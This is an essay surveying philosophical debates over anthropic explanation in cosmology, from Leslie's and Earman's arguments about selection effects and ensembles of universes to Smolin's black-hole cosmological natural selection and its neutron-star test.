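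Another of Leslie's examples suggests that even initial conditions can need explaining. He imagined geologists finding the words MADE BY GOD in the crystal patterns of granite all over the world, and a philosopher who assures them that no other laws of nature were really possible. Leslie used this to mock the idea that the constants had to be as they are, but it also bears on Mellor's argument. If the initial conditions of the universe spelled out a sentence, there would have been no physical chance, high or low, of their doing so, but hardly anyone would say that there was nothing to explain. We would suspect an author because an author would make the sentence more likely. That comparison requires degrees of belief, which need not come from physical chances. Leslie's defence therefore depends on whether there are reasonable degrees of belief about initial conditions, which are easier to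 find for an English sentence than for a number.

### Why the ensemble and selection need each other

Leslie thought that an ensemble is of little use on its own. It explains what we see only in combination with an observer selection effect, a bias in our evidence that arises because observers can see only places that allow them to exist. He illustrates this with three men, each of whom is looking at a sonnet that a monkey has supposedly typed by chance:

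- Mr Henry learns that vast numbers of other men are in similar rooms with similar monkeys. This should not reassure him. He would have been there whatever his monkey typed, so he should have expected to see gibberish.
- Mr Richard learns that there was only one monkey, and that somebody would have shot him at its first mistake. He could not have seen anything but a sonnet, but he still has no reason to believe that one monkey typed it by luck.
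- Mr Thomas learns that there were vast numbers of monkeys, each paired with a man who would live only if his monkey typed a sonnet. A few survivors were to be expected, and every one of them was bound to be looking at a sonnet.

We agree with Mr Thomas on the ensemble hypothesis. Mr Richard's case shows that there is more to the new question than there seems to be. As a matter of logic, observers find themselves in universes that permit observers, whether there is one universe or a billion. The ensemble has to explain why there are any observers, and selection then explains why none of them sees a barren universe.

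Some simple arithmetic makes the division of labour clearer. Let p be the chance that any one universe permits life, and let N be the number of universes. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one permits life is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a million, the probability that life arises somewhere is 63 per cent with a million universes and more than 99 per cent with five million. The chance for any particular universe is still one in a million. This is what Leslie means when he says that other universes would make our existence less amazing without making it any less lucky. He asks only for a "fair chance" that life would arise somewhere, and allows that 1 per cent could be enough if no rival explanation did better. In this example, about ten thousand universes would give a 1 per cent chance, so Leslie's explanation needs far fewer universes than Carter's ensemble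 contains.

Talk of finding ourselves somewhere may suggest that we were disembodied spirits waiting for a suitable universe. Leslie replies with a story about a mad scientist who freezes millions of fertilised human eggs. For each egg she fishes for ten seconds with tackle that accepts only fish of one exact length, and she destroys the egg if she catches nothing. A boy who grows from one of the few surviving eggs could not have grown from any other, so the story does not suppose that he might have been somebody else. He has been extraordinarily lucky, but he has no reason to doubt the scientist's account. If she said that she had kept a single egg and fished for it once, he should refuse to believe her.

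In all these cases Leslie judges an explanation by whether it reduces amazement, though he admits that this is only a fairly reliable sign. The philosopher David Lewis had pointed out to him that if a single shuffle had put a pack of cards into perfect order, learning this would make us more amazed. Leslie answers that we would need exceptionally strong evidence before we believed it.

### Rees's clothes shop

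Rees compares our universe to a suit from a ready-made clothes shop. If the shop has a large stock, a customer should not be surprised to find a suit that fits, and he need not suppose a tailor made it for him. The comparison is looser than Leslie's stories because observers, unlike the customer, do not exist before their universe and cannot look for another or go without one.

In *Many Universes?* (2002), an essay for the website Edge, Rees adds a way to test the comparison, which would fail if our universe turned out to be more specially adjusted than our existence requires. He uses the Earth's orbit as a model. A very elongated orbit would boil the oceans at one end and freeze them at the other, but life could tolerate an eccentricity (how far an orbit departs from a circle) of at least 0.1. If all eccentricities between zero and one are equally likely to begin with, and observers need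 a value below 0.1, then only one inhabited planet in ten thousand would have a value below 0.00001. Finding ourselves on such a planet would be strong evidence against that account. The Earth's actual eccentricity is about 0.017, and about one inhabited planet in six would have a value that low or lower, so the Earth's orbit is consistent with the account.

Boltzmann's theory of chance regions fails the same test. Small departures from equilibrium are far more common than large ones, so if he were right we should expect to live in the smallest region that could support us. The orderly region we see is enormously larger than that.

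These tests go further than Leslie's defence, which explains only why we see a universe that permits life. Rees also asks whether ours is typical of life-permitting universes, and to answer that he needs to know how common each value was before selection.

### Smith's deduction and Kitcher's model

The American philosopher Quentin Smith defended anthropic explanation without relying on other universes. In *The anthropic principle and many-worlds cosmologies*, Smith (1985) proposed that one state of affairs explains another if a description of the second follows from a set of sentences that includes a description of the first. The first need not cause the second. He wrote Dicke's argument about the age of the universe as a deduction:

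1. Every intelligent organism consists of heavy elements formed inside stars, and lives on a planet.
2. These elements and planets do not exist together before the time of the shortest-lived stars or after the time of the longest-lived ones.
3. Intelligent organisms exist now.
4. Therefore the present age of the universe lies between the lifetimes of the shortest-lived and the longest-lived stars.

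Smith's definition is so broad that it would allow frost on the ground to explain the cold. It would also allow the condemned man to explain his survival by deducing from his being alive that all fifty sharpshooters missed, a response Leslie considers inadequate. Mosterin (2004), in *Anthropic Explanations in Cosmology*, objects that the weak principle is a pattern of inference, not of explanation.

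But Smith also claimed that deductions like Dicke's fit a stricter account of explanation, the philosopher Philip Kitcher's unification model. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* traces the modern study of explanation to a 1948 article by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. On Hempel's account, to explain a fact is usually to deduce it from laws of nature and particular conditions. A well-known problem is that one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, although the shadow does not explain the height. To solve this, Kitcher assesses arguments together. An argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to the set of arguments that derives the most facts from the fewest and most demanding patterns of argument.

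Dicke's reasoning follows a pattern that unifies a wide range of facts. Observers need a certain condition, the condition holds only within a certain range, and there are observers here, so our own situation must lie within that range. We can infer in the same way that we live on a planet and not in a cloud of hydrogen, that the planet has an ozone layer, that nuclear forces are strong enough to bind nuclei, and that space is nearly flat.

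It is less clear whether it is the right kind. Kitcher excludes the argument from a flagpole's shadow to its height because we can already derive the height from how people made the flagpole, and derivations of the same type give the sizes of objects that cast no shadow. The shadow argument therefore adds a pattern of reasoning but no new conclusions. By this standard, our need for protection from ultraviolet light does not explain the ozone layer, because chemistry already does. Dicke's argument does better, since the big bang theory describes every age of the universe and does not single out the present one. The curvature argument would count as an explanation only until somebody derived the curvature from physics. That is close to Carter's position in 1974, when he called the ensemble a last resort, except that Smith's version has no ensemble.

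Another worry about Kitcher's model is that an excessive desire for unity will lead scientists to impose artificial structure on the world. Roland argues in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* that Kitcher has no satisfactory answer to this. An ozone layer and the curvature of space, for example, have little in common apart from our dependence on them.

Smith left out other universes because he saw no good reason to believe in them. People postulate them because a universe with observers would otherwise be so improbable. But if the constants can vary, Smith argued, so can the laws that connect minds with matter, and in other universes consciousness might depend on radio waves instead of neurons. A universe with observers of some kind may then be quite probable. Leslie answered arguments from exotic life with an analogy. If a bullet hits one of a few flies on a large, otherwise bare patch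 of wall, we suspect a marksman or a great many bullets, even if flies cover the rest of the wall. Similarly, fine tuning calls for an explanation if small changes to our own universe would leave it lifeless, even if very different universes would contain life. This reply works if the laws of mind stay fixed while the constants vary slightly, which Smith refused to assume. The two men were still arguing in 1994, when the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* printed Smith's *Anthropic explanations in cosmology* and, directly after it, Leslie's *Fine tuning can be important*.

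### A fact about the world or a fact about us

If the defence succeeds, it explains why everyone who measures the curvature of space finds it small. Critics can reply that this is a fact about observers, whereas physicists wanted to know about space. Earman makes the same complaint when he remarks that the fishing net does not explain the size of any fish.

But the net does help to explain why the catch contains no short fish, and the contents of a catch are as much a part of the world as the length of a fish. Where observers live is also an objective matter. Sherrilyn Roush makes a related point about the weak principle in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*. A method can mention human beings without being subjective, and science may have to mention them to be objective. An astronomer who ignores the limits of her telescope will draw worse conclusions about the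 sky than one who allows for them.

However, the two facts are distinct only if other universes exist. If ours is the only universe, saying that all observers live in nearly flat space adds little to saying that the universe is nearly flat and has observers in it, because there is no barren universe for selection to exclude. A physicist who doubts the ensemble therefore has no reason to accept the new question in place of the old one.

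Leslie concedes that other universes did not make ours any more likely to permit life and do not replace an ordinary causal account of how life arose. He compares our universe to a Mr Green, who wins a million dollars in a lottery with a hundred thousand tickets. The organisers sold most of the tickets, so it is not surprising that somebody won, and Mr Green needs no special explanation of why it was him. But if he wants to know how his ticket came to have the winning number, he has to ask about the printing, and the number of tickets sold is irrelevant.

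## The case that selection removes surprise but explains nothing

Critics of anthropic explanation go further than Leslie's concession about the lottery. They agree that selection can correct a bad inference and remove our surprise, but deny that it explains any feature of the universe. Some hold that this is true even if the ensemble exists.

### Dirac and Dicke as a problem about evidence

Earman treats the dispute between Dirac and Dicke as one about evidence. Dirac thought the agreement between his large numbers supported a theory in which gravity weakens over time, and Dicke thought it did not. Bayes's theorem is the usual tool for settling such a question. If two theories start out equally probable, the odds between them after an observation equal the ratio of the observation's probability under one theory to its probability under the other.

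Suppose that we divide cosmic history into a thousand equal stretches, and that Dirac's numbers agree in only one of them under the standard big bang theory but in all of them under his own. If the present is equally likely to be any of the thousand, the agreement we observe is a thousand times more probable on Dirac's theory, which raises that theory's probability from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

Earman objects that this calculation omits part of the evidence. Bayesian reasoning requires us to use everything we know, and we also know L, that life such as ours now exists. If C is the coincidence and Pr(C | T) is the probability of C if theory T is true, the quantity we need is

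Pr(C and L | T) = Pr(C | L and T) × Pr(L | T).

Dicke had shown that even under the standard theory, creatures like us should expect the numbers to agree, so the first factor on the right is about one for both theories. If the second factor is also the same for both, the odds stay even, and the coincidence gives no reason to prefer Dirac's theory.

Nothing in this calculation is specific to cosmology. Earman calls the weak principle "a corollary of a truism of confirmation theory", the truism being that we should judge theories on all the evidence. He also thinks minds play no special part in it, since stars and planets with carbon chemistry but no life would restrict the age of the universe just as well. On this reading, the substance of Dicke's and Carter's work is the astrophysics that puts the first factor close to one.

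Earman complains that anthropic writers neglect the second factor, the probability of life. He illustrates this with the steady-state theory, in which new matter appears continually and the universe has no beginning. That theory gives no reason for the expansion rate to match the lifetime of a star, so the match seems to count against it. But a steady-state universe would probably contain many places suitable for life, and a typical big bang universe might not. If the match were ten times less probable in the steady-state theory and life ten times more probable, the odds would be even. (Tipler turned the abundance of life against the theory. In a steady-state universe, he argued, aliens should have overrun us by now.)

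The same factor is a problem for Dicke in the example of the thousand stretches. Under the standard theory, life can exist in only one of them, so the probability that it exists now is at most one in a thousand. Under Dirac's theory, which lets planets last indefinitely, life might exist in half of them. The odds would then favour Dirac again, by at least five hundred to one.

To restore the tie between the standard theory and Dirac's, we have to deny that the present was picked at random from all periods, including those without life. A theory then only has to make it probable that life exists at some time, and the standard theory may do that as well as Dirac's. Dicke reasoned this way, but his reasoning does not follow from the rule about total evidence alone, because it also depends on what we treat as random.

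Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, raise a different difficulty. Cosmological theories describe quantities such as densities and expansion rates but have no term for life, so it is unclear what value Pr(L | T) could have. Azhar and Linnemann recommend replacing observers with something the theory can describe, such as heavy elements or sufficiently energetic stars.

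Azhar and Linnemann take an example from Barrow and Tipler. A carbon nucleus holds together only if the nuclear force can overcome the electric repulsion between its six protons. If the nuclear force keeps its measured strength, the fine-structure constant can be at most about 16 times its actual value of 1/137. The calculation requires carbon to be stable but does not refer to observers. Azhar and Linnemann agree with Earman that this kind of reasoning removes our surprise at a constant's value but does not explain the value in the way that physical theories usually do.

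### Inference without explanation

Mosterin (2002), in *Examen del principio antropico en cosmologia*, reduces the weak principle to a rule of logic that the Stoics already knew. If A cannot occur without B, and A occurs, then B occurs. If protons and electrons had charges of different sizes, all atoms would repel one another and solid objects would fly apart. Stones exist, so the charges are equal in size. The conclusion is correct, but nobody would claim stones explain the charges. Mosterin thinks the existence of human beings explains no more than the existence of stones, and suggests the principle could have been named after cockroaches or washing machines.

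Mosterin compares anthropic explanations to the absurd claims that it is raining because someone has opened an umbrella, that a man committed a crime because he is now in prison, and that a woman did not die a virgin because her grandson is now writing. The grandson's writing is excellent evidence that she did not die a virgin, but it does not explain why. Similarly, our need for oxygen does not explain why the atmosphere contains it, since the oxygen was there two billion years before we were. According to Mosterin, theorists of explanation agree on few things, but they do agree that effects do not explain their causes and that the future does not explain the past. Only a wider theory from which the constants followed would explain them, and he allows that there may be no such theory.

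Putting the argument in Bayesian form does not change Mosterin's mind. Let R be the claim that the constants lie in the range that permits life. We might give R a probability of one in a thousand before considering that life exists, and close to one afterwards. Mosterin accepts the calculation, though he finds it strange to treat all of modern cosmology as background knowledge and the existence of life as new evidence. But becoming more confident that R is true does not explain why it is true. In *Anthropic explanations in cosmology* he calls both forms of the argument tautologies that cannot predict anything new.

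An example in his own paper counts against this charge of sterility. In the early 1950s Hoyle was trying to work out how stars make carbon. Two helium nuclei can join to form beryllium, but the beryllium breaks up so quickly that it should hardly ever capture the third helium nucleus it needs to become carbon. Hoyle concluded that carbon must have an energy level about 7.6 million electronvolts above its lowest state, which would make the capture much easier. Experimenters then found the level where he had predicted it.

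Mosterin uses the case to argue that anthropic reasoning has never led to a discovery, since Hoyle started from the abundance of carbon and did not mention life. That is a fair point about the word "anthropic", but Hoyle's argument has the form that Mosterin calls sterile: carbon is plentiful, it could not be plentiful without the energy level, so the level exists. We can learn a great deal from inferences of this form when the necessary condition is hard to work out. The example still supports Mosterin's main claim, because the energy level explains the abundance of carbon, not the other way around.

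A defender of the ensemble can accept all this and deny that his explanation reverses cause and effect. In every universe the curvature comes first, and too much of it prevents observers from arising, as Carter argued. This explains why observers occur only where space is nearly flat. Similarly, if someone asks why it is always raining when he sees a street full of open umbrellas, we can answer that rain makes people open them.

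If ours is the only universe, there is no such pattern to explain. Mosterin cites the philosopher Patrick Wilson for the view that, if there is an ensemble, it does all the explaining and the anthropic principle does none. This overstates the ensemble's role, because without selection it would help us no more than the other monkeys helped Leslie's Mr Henry.

Ernan McMullin, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, gives a better reason for mentioning observers than Mosterin allows. In *Anthropic Explanation in Cosmology*, McMullin (2005) points out that beetles and oak trees require the same conditions that we do. But beetles do not ask why the universe suits them, so no selection effect arises in their case. Although observers add nothing to the physics of carbon or curvature, they matter because the defender's question is about what the people who ask it could have found.

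### Harry and the dart board

Earman uses a story to show what selection leaves unexplained. Harry's car skids on a wet road, jumps the guard rail and starts to plunge towards rocks a hundred feet below. He wakes up in bed with no broken bones. He should not be surprised that he does not observe his own body in pieces, because then he would not be observing anything, but he has every right to be surprised that his body is not in pieces.

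The story makes much the same point as Leslie's firing squad, but Earman uses it for a different purpose. Physicists who marvel at fine-tuning are puzzled because they already know that life requires it, so a proof that life requires it can hardly end their puzzlement. Earman adds that careful writers such as Collins and Hawking avoid this mistake, since they combine the requirement with an ensemble of universes. He then asks what the ensemble contributes if its other members are merely possible.

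The usual claim is that universes like ours make up a tiny part of the ensemble but most of its cognizable subset. Earman asks what the measure behind this claim means. For coin tosses, a set of sequences has a small measure when a coin would be unlikely to produce any sequence in it. Universes have no equivalent of the coin, so Earman imagines a Cosmic Dart Board. Each point on the board stands for a possible universe, and the area of a region equals the measure of the universes in it. A Creator throws one dart at random and creates whichever universe it hits.

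Suppose one millionth of the possible universes permit observers. If a universe is picked at random, the chance that it permits observers is one in a million, and noticing that nobody could have asked about any other result doesn't change that. The chance would be higher if a Creator aimed for a universe with observers, but then design would explain the result and selection would add nothing to the explanation. The Creator could equally have aimed for a flat universe directly, without considering observers.

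Alternatively, perhaps no process chose our universe from among the others. David Lewis held that every possible world is as real as ours and that "actual" works like "now", which picks out a time without giving it any special status. On this view there is no improbable choice to explain. Earman concludes that either there was an improbable choice, which selection does not make any less improbable, or there was none and selection is unnecessary.

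This is a strong objection to an ensemble of mere possibilities. It is much weaker against Lewis's worlds, which form an even larger ensemble than Carter's. If they are all real, we can still ask why their inhabitants see the curvature they do, and selection is at least a possible answer.

Earman also considers whether the improbability lies in our observations rather than in the universe. He calls it nonsensical to treat our observations as a random sample from all the possible big bang universes, since if the standard theory is true we have only observed the one we live in. We might reply that we did not know which one that was before we looked. Earman answers that if ignorance is all that puzzles us, we can remove it by looking.

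The best reply to the dart board is to throw more darts. If the universe is really a collection of many regions with different properties, some of them may well permit life, and the people in those regions will see what such regions contain. Earman agrees that selection would then do for regions what it did for ages in Dicke's argument. He asks for some reason to believe in the collection, and finds most of the proposals inadequate:

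- Wheeler imagined a universe that repeatedly collapses and expands again with new properties. If one cycle expanded fast enough it would never collapse, and the series would end there. General relativity also provides no way to trace anything from one cycle into the next.
- Ellis described an infinite universe whose regions expand and contract in different ways. This is consistent with general relativity, but he designed it for anthropic purposes and gave no other reason to believe in it. It also offers no plausible way to vary the strength of gravity from region to region.
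- The physicist Andrei Linde proposed a version of inflation, the theory that the early universe went through a burst of extremely rapid expansion. In his version, a field that affects the properties of particles took different values in different places at the big bang. The result is many mini-universes, each larger than everything we can observe, with different particles and even different numbers of dimensions.

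Earman thought Linde's proposal the most promising, but in 1987 he considered it speculation. If independent evidence came to support it and the particle physics behind it, he wrote, anthropic theorists would have "the kind of playing field they desire". He did not accept our puzzlement as a substitute for that evidence. If I am puzzled because I assume that there is only one universe, I have a reason to examine the assumption, but not to conclude that it is false.

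### Mellor's objection to chances without a history

Earman's concession suggests that a real ensemble would at least explain something. Mellor denied even this in *Too Many Universes*. His argument in outline is:

1. Probabilities explain a fact only if they are physical probabilities, or chances, which exist whatever anyone knows or believes.
2. The chance of an event depends on the conditions that precede it.
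3. Nothing precedes the initial conditions of a universe.
4. Initial conditions therefore have no chances, high or low.
5. Any probability that an ensemble gives them can only measure our ignorance.
6. Therefore the ensemble does not explain them.

The argument uses a familiar distinction between two kinds of probability. Before I toss a coin, it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. After it has landed under my hand, the outcome is settled, and my 50 per cent reflects only my uncertainty. New information can raise this second kind of probability without explaining anything. Seeing a friend come in with a wet coat makes me more confident that it is raining, but it does not explain why it is raining.

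Mellor thinks that physicists who call the initial curvature of space improbable are describing their own ignorance, so the curvature presents no puzzle for an ensemble to solve. McMullin doubts that a puzzle needs probabilities. He agrees with sceptics that nobody can assign numerical probabilities here, especially to the constants. But a tiny change in an early condition would have prevented everything that followed, and he thinks it reasonable to ask whether there is an explanation for why the universe's later history depends so closely on its beginning.

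The first step of the argument is the weakest, because some explanations contain no probabilities. Suppose a conductor holds auditions for a choir and turns away everyone who cannot sing in tune. The auditions explain why the choir has no bad singers, even if we know nothing about anyone's chances of being musical. They do not explain why any particular member can sing, for which we would have to look into her childhood and lessons. Carter's argument about features common to all cognizable universes is of this type. If the ensemble covers every combination of constants, it is certain to include some universes with observers.

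Mellor could answer that the conductor selected the players, whereas nobody turns away barren universes. But the physics of a barren universe excludes observers as effectively as an audition excludes unsuitable players. For an ensemble of this size, it is hard to see why the explanation should need to cite a chance.

For smaller ensembles, whether Mellor's objection applies depends on how the ensemble arose. If some physical process produces universes with varying constants, as in Linde's proposal, the process may give each outcome a chance in Mellor's own sense. But Mellor's objection seems right for a large but limited ensemble that no process produced, because calling it likely to include a universe with observers would only express ignorance.

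### McMullin on explaining and explaining away

McMullin is more sympathetic than Earman but no less demanding. He agrees with Mosterin that a necessary condition is not an explanation. In his view, an ensemble of actual universes supplies what was missing, and he is willing to say that it explains why we find ourselves in a universe with such special initial conditions. He adds that in another sense it explains away the fine-tuning, because nothing turns out to have been tuned.

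McMullin also suspects that physicists proposed so many universes, without any independent evidence for them, because they wanted to save an old assumption. Descartes supposed that the present world would develop from particles in motion, however they were arranged at the start. In *Indifference principle and anthropic principle in cosmology* (1993), McMullin called this the indifference principle, and he thinks that later cosmologists continued to rely on it. The principle seemed to have failed when calculations in the early 1970s indicated that only a very precise initial density could lead to a universe like ours. An ensemble restores it by replacing a chaos of particles with a chaos of universes, so the starting point again need not be special.

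McMullin lists four ways to respond to fine-tuning. It may be chance, it may disappear as physics improves, there may be many universes, or a Creator may have had a purpose. He does not think that fine-tuning alone is a good enough reason to believe in either many universes or a Creator, because each requires "a giant ontological leap". To believe in many universes, he thinks we would also need a physical theory that implies them and is supported by evidence from our own. He is especially doubtful about universes with different constants, because no established theory describes how constants could vary.

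McMullin and Earman thus impose the same condition, but it applies to whether we should believe the explanation. A detective who says the butler did it needs evidence, but her story would explain the death if it were true. The condition does not settle whether an ensemble would explain anything if we knew it was real.

### Three senses of "explain"

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because these writers use the word "explain" in three ways. Suppose Harry asks his doctor why he is unhurt. She might tell him that a pine tree caught his car. She might say that engineers have put nets below that bend, so four out of five drivers who go over it now survive. Or she might say that thousands of cars leave mountain roads every year, that a few of the drivers are unhurt, and that only drivers who survive ask her this question.

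Mosterin wants an answer that gives a cause, as the pine tree does, although for the constants he would also accept a law that implied their values. The ensemble provides neither a cause nor such a law for our universe. At most it allows a causal account of where observers occur.

The nets make it likely that Harry in particular would survive, but other universes do not make it likely that ours in particular would contain observers. They may make it likely that some universe does, just as thousands of accidents make it likely that some driver escapes. Leslie thinks this is enough for an explanation if selection accounts for the rest. Mellor would ask whether the probability that some universe contains observers is a physical chance, as the probability that some driver escapes plainly is.

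The number of accidents gives Harry no cause and does not improve his own chances, but it may still leave him less amazed. Leslie takes a loss of amazement as a fairly reliable sign that we have found an explanation. Earman allows that selection can relieve puzzlement if the ensemble is real, but he does not think the puzzlement was always justified. He imagines mud worms who are filled with wonder when they discover that they would die if mud conducted heat slightly differently. They might calm down on learning that there are many kinds of mud and that worms live only in the kinds that suit them, but they would still not know why their own mud conducts heat as it does.

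Carter did not say which of these he meant when he wrote about turning predictions into explanations. In 1974 he would have preferred a derivation from a deeper theory, and such a derivation would meet Mosterin's standard.

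## The case for seeking a deeper theory instead

Many physicists share Carter's preference for deriving the constants from a deeper theory. They may grant that an ensemble would explain what observers see, but they think appealing to one is bad scientific practice because it gives people a reason to stop looking for such a theory. Ellis quotes the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose's complaint that theorists tend to invoke the anthropic principle "whenever they do not have a good enough theory". Ellis lists the physicists David Gross and Lee Smolin as fellow opponents, and Linde, Rees, Leonard Susskind and Steven Weinberg as supporters.

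The history of Carter's own example supports Penrose's complaint about the habits of theorists, though the complaint does not show that any anthropic explanation is false. In 1974 Carter could derive the near-flatness of space only from the needs of observers. In 1981 Alan Guth proposed inflation, which would make space nearly flat whether or not anyone lived in it. During inflation the density of energy hardly changes, while the curvature of space falls by a factor of four each time distances double. After ninety doublings it has fallen by a factor of about 10⁵⁴, so even a strongly curved region ends up looking flat. Inflation may need special conditions to begin, but a physicist satisfied with the ensemble would have had little reason to look for it.

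### The search for a unique theory

Attempts to derive the constants have gone much worse. In his 2004 essay *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Smolin counts about 35 adjustable constants in the standard theories of particles and cosmology. Physicists expected this total to fall as they unified the forces of nature. The simplest theory to unify all the forces except gravity predicted that protons decay at a certain rate, but experiments ruled out that rate. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle an undiscovered partner, raises the number of constants in particle physics from about 20 to more than 100.

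String theory, which describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings, was supposed to be unique. But it requires ten dimensions, and the six we don't see can curl up in a great many ways. Smolin (2012), in *A perspective on the landscape problem*, quotes the physicist Andrew Strominger, who found vast numbers of solutions in 1986 and wrote that "all predictive power seems to have been lost". By 2004 theorists estimated that the theory had between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10⁵⁰⁰ versions, each with its own particles and constants. Physicists call this collection the landscape.

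Carter said that failures of this kind would count in favour of the ensemble, but they might mean only that physicists have not yet found the right theory. Ellis points out that even with a unique theory, we could still ask why its mathematical principles happen to lead to life.

### Smolin's two premises

Smolin, who works at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, does not object to other universes as such. He objects to a form of anthropic reasoning that he finds common among cosmologists and string theorists, and which he reduces to two premises:

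- **A.** There is a very large ensemble of universes, completely or almost completely cut off from one another, in which the constants differ.
- **B.** The constants vary at random across the ensemble, and the values in our universe are rare.

Smolin follows the philosopher Karl Popper in requiring a scientific theory to be falsifiable, meaning that some feasible experiment could show it to be false. He argues that no experiment could falsify A and B. Whatever property we discover in our universe, at least one member of the ensemble has it, namely ours. An improbable result would not count against the premises either, because our universe is already improbable under B.

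Smolin insists on falsifiability because it lets scientists settle disagreements with evidence. If no result can count against a theory, its supporters and critics may remain divided forever.

He omits a step in the second half of his argument. Values that are rare in the whole ensemble may be common among universes with observers, and a prediction about what observers see depends only on how common the values are among those universes. Rees used this reasoning in his test of the Earth's orbit.

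But Rees could calculate the odds only because he assumed that all eccentricities were equally likely to begin with. Under B, the constants vary at random, but B doesn't specify how likely each value is, so a defender can choose the probabilities after seeing the data. Smolin's objection therefore holds against an ensemble without a definite measure, such as the one Carter defined in 1974.

Smolin would accept an ensemble produced by a definite physical mechanism if almost every universe in it that contained life also had some further property. Life must not depend on this property, known physics must not already imply it, and an experiment must be able to show whether our universe has it. If our universe turned out to lack the property, physicists could reject the mechanism.

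### Hoyle's carbon prediction

Defenders of anthropic reasoning often answer that it has already made one successful prediction, of an energy level in carbon. In the usual story, Hoyle reasoned in 1953 that the level must exist because he was made of carbon. Kragh calls this a myth in *When is a prediction anthropic?*, a historical study of the episode.

Hoyle built on the work of the physicist Edwin Salpeter. In 1951 Salpeter calculated how fast red giants, old stars with very hot cores, could make carbon from helium and short-lived beryllium, which is present at roughly one nucleus for every ten billion of helium. He noted that a suitable energy level in carbon could make the process a thousand times faster. He later said he had lacked the nerve to rely on a level that nobody had found.

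Hoyle reconsidered the calculation during a visit to the California Institute of Technology. He found that stars would turn their carbon into oxygen too quickly for much of it to survive. To get the observed proportions, roughly one carbon nucleus for every three of oxygen, he needed carbon to form about ten million times faster than Salpeter had calculated. This required a level at about 7.68 million electronvolts. There had been hints of a level near this energy, including a 1940 measurement that a better experiment later failed to confirm, but Hoyle's figure was more definite. A group led by Ward Whaling then produced carbon by firing heavy hydrogen nuclei at nitrogen and found the level at 7.68 ± 0.03 million electronvolts.

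Hoyle's premise was therefore that carbon and oxygen are plentiful in certain proportions. Kragh found no mention of life in what Hoyle and his colleagues published about the level at the time. Hoyle first connected the level with living creatures in a 1965 book, and the story that he had made an anthropic prediction became common only in the 1980s. His own interpretation also changed. In 1982 he suggested that a "superintellect" had interfered with physics, and in the 1990s he described his prediction as an early use of the weak anthropic principle.

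A defender can say that Hoyle's motives are irrelevant if the argument itself was anthropic. Smolin replies by setting out its steps:

1. Life requires plenty of carbon.
2. The universe contains plenty of carbon.
3. According to known physics, it could not do so unless carbon had the energy level.
4. Therefore carbon has the energy level.

The conclusion still follows if we delete step 1. Smolin also argues that if Whaling's group had found nothing, physicists would have checked the calculation or looked for another source of carbon, but would not have questioned whether life needs carbon. Replacing step 1 with the claim that we live in one of many universes and could only have found ourselves in one with carbon does not help either. Smolin makes the same criticism of Weinberg's prediction about the cosmological constant, where the premise that matters is that galaxies exist.

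The existence of observers would also have been too weak a premise for Hoyle. It shows that there is enough carbon to make our bodies, but Hoyle needed to know the ratio of carbon to oxygen.

Carter could accept all of this, since he wanted the ensemble for explanation, not prediction. The success of Hoyle's prediction is therefore no evidence for other universes, but they might still help explain why carbon has such a convenient energy level.

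Whether selection could explain the level's position depends on how easily the level might have been somewhere else. *Anthropic considerations in nuclear physics* (2014) examines how the level shifts as a fundamental constant changes. Carbon forms quickly if the level is close to the combined energy of a helium nucleus and a beryllium nucleus. If the level stayed close over a wide range of values of the constant, most universes would have it in the right place anyway, and there would be little for selection to explain.

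The calculations Kragh reviews have mixed results. In 1989 Mario Livio and colleagues found that the gap between the level and this combined energy could be about a fifth larger without disrupting carbon production. Weinberg concluded from similar figures that it was "not such a close call after all". Heinz Oberhummer and colleagues instead varied the strength of the nuclear force, and found that a change of about half a per cent would make stars produce either carbon or oxygen, but not both. These results are compatible if a small change in the force moves the level a long way.

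### Universes that reproduce through black holes

In his 2012 essay, Smolin argues that science can explain a state of affairs only by showing that logic requires it or that earlier causes produced it. Since a great many sets of laws seem to be mathematically consistent, he concludes that our laws must have a history. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in the nineteenth century that laws of nature are products of evolution, and Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection supplies a mechanism.

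When a very massive star dies, its core can collapse into a black hole. General relativity predicts that time ends inside, but in the 1960s Wheeler and DeWitt conjectured that quantum effects would turn the collapse into the expansion of a new universe that we could never see. Smolin adds that the new universe's constants differ slightly and randomly from its parent's. Universes that make many black holes then leave many descendants that resemble them. After enough generations, most universes have constants near a local peak of black hole production, where a small change in any constant would usually reduce the number of black holes.

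According to Smolin, our universe contains about 10¹⁸ black holes, most of which come from massive stars. These stars form in gas clouds that cool mainly through radiation from carbon monoxide, while dust made of carbon and ice shields the clouds from starlight. A universe without carbon and oxygen would therefore make fewer black holes. In this theory the constants favour black holes, and this also favours life because life needs some of the same things. But Smolin does not count the existence of carbon as a successful prediction, since we could not have found ourselves in a universe without it.

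Smolin's theory still needs an ensemble, and it needs our universe to be a typical member. He criticises other cosmologists for assuming that our civilisation is typical of all civilisations. His own assumption is safer if nearly all universes with life have the predicted property, because ours would then have to be very unusual to lack it.

### The weight of neutron stars

To test the theory, Smolin needed a constant that affects black holes but not life. He chose the mass of the strange quark, a heavier relative of the quarks in protons and neutrons. It may affect neutron stars, the dense remnants of collapsed stars that were too light to become black holes. The physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown argued that if the strange quark is light enough, particles called kaons accumulate inside a neutron star, which then collapses into a black hole if its mass exceeds about 1.5 times that of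 the Sun. With a heavier strange quark, neutron stars could have more than twice the Sun's mass.

If Smolin is right, the strange quark should be light, because a light strange quark lowers the maximum mass of neutron stars and so leads to more black holes. A single very heavy neutron star would show that the strange quark is not light enough. A universe with a slightly lighter one would then produce more black holes than ours, contrary to his theory. *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* estimates that a heavy strange quark would reduce the number of black holes at least tenfold.

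The neutron star mass that would refute the theory has varied. In 1997 *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* put it at 2.5 solar masses. In 2004 Smolin predicted an upper limit of 1.6, though he said only a star of 2.5 would certainly refute him. All well-measured neutron stars were then below 1.5. In *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008), Brown, Lee and Rho accepted that a star of about two solar masses would seriously threaten or simply falsify both the low limit and Smolin's theory. In 2010 astronomers reported a star of 1.97 solar masses. Smolin's 2012 essay raised the limit to two, which let the theory survive.

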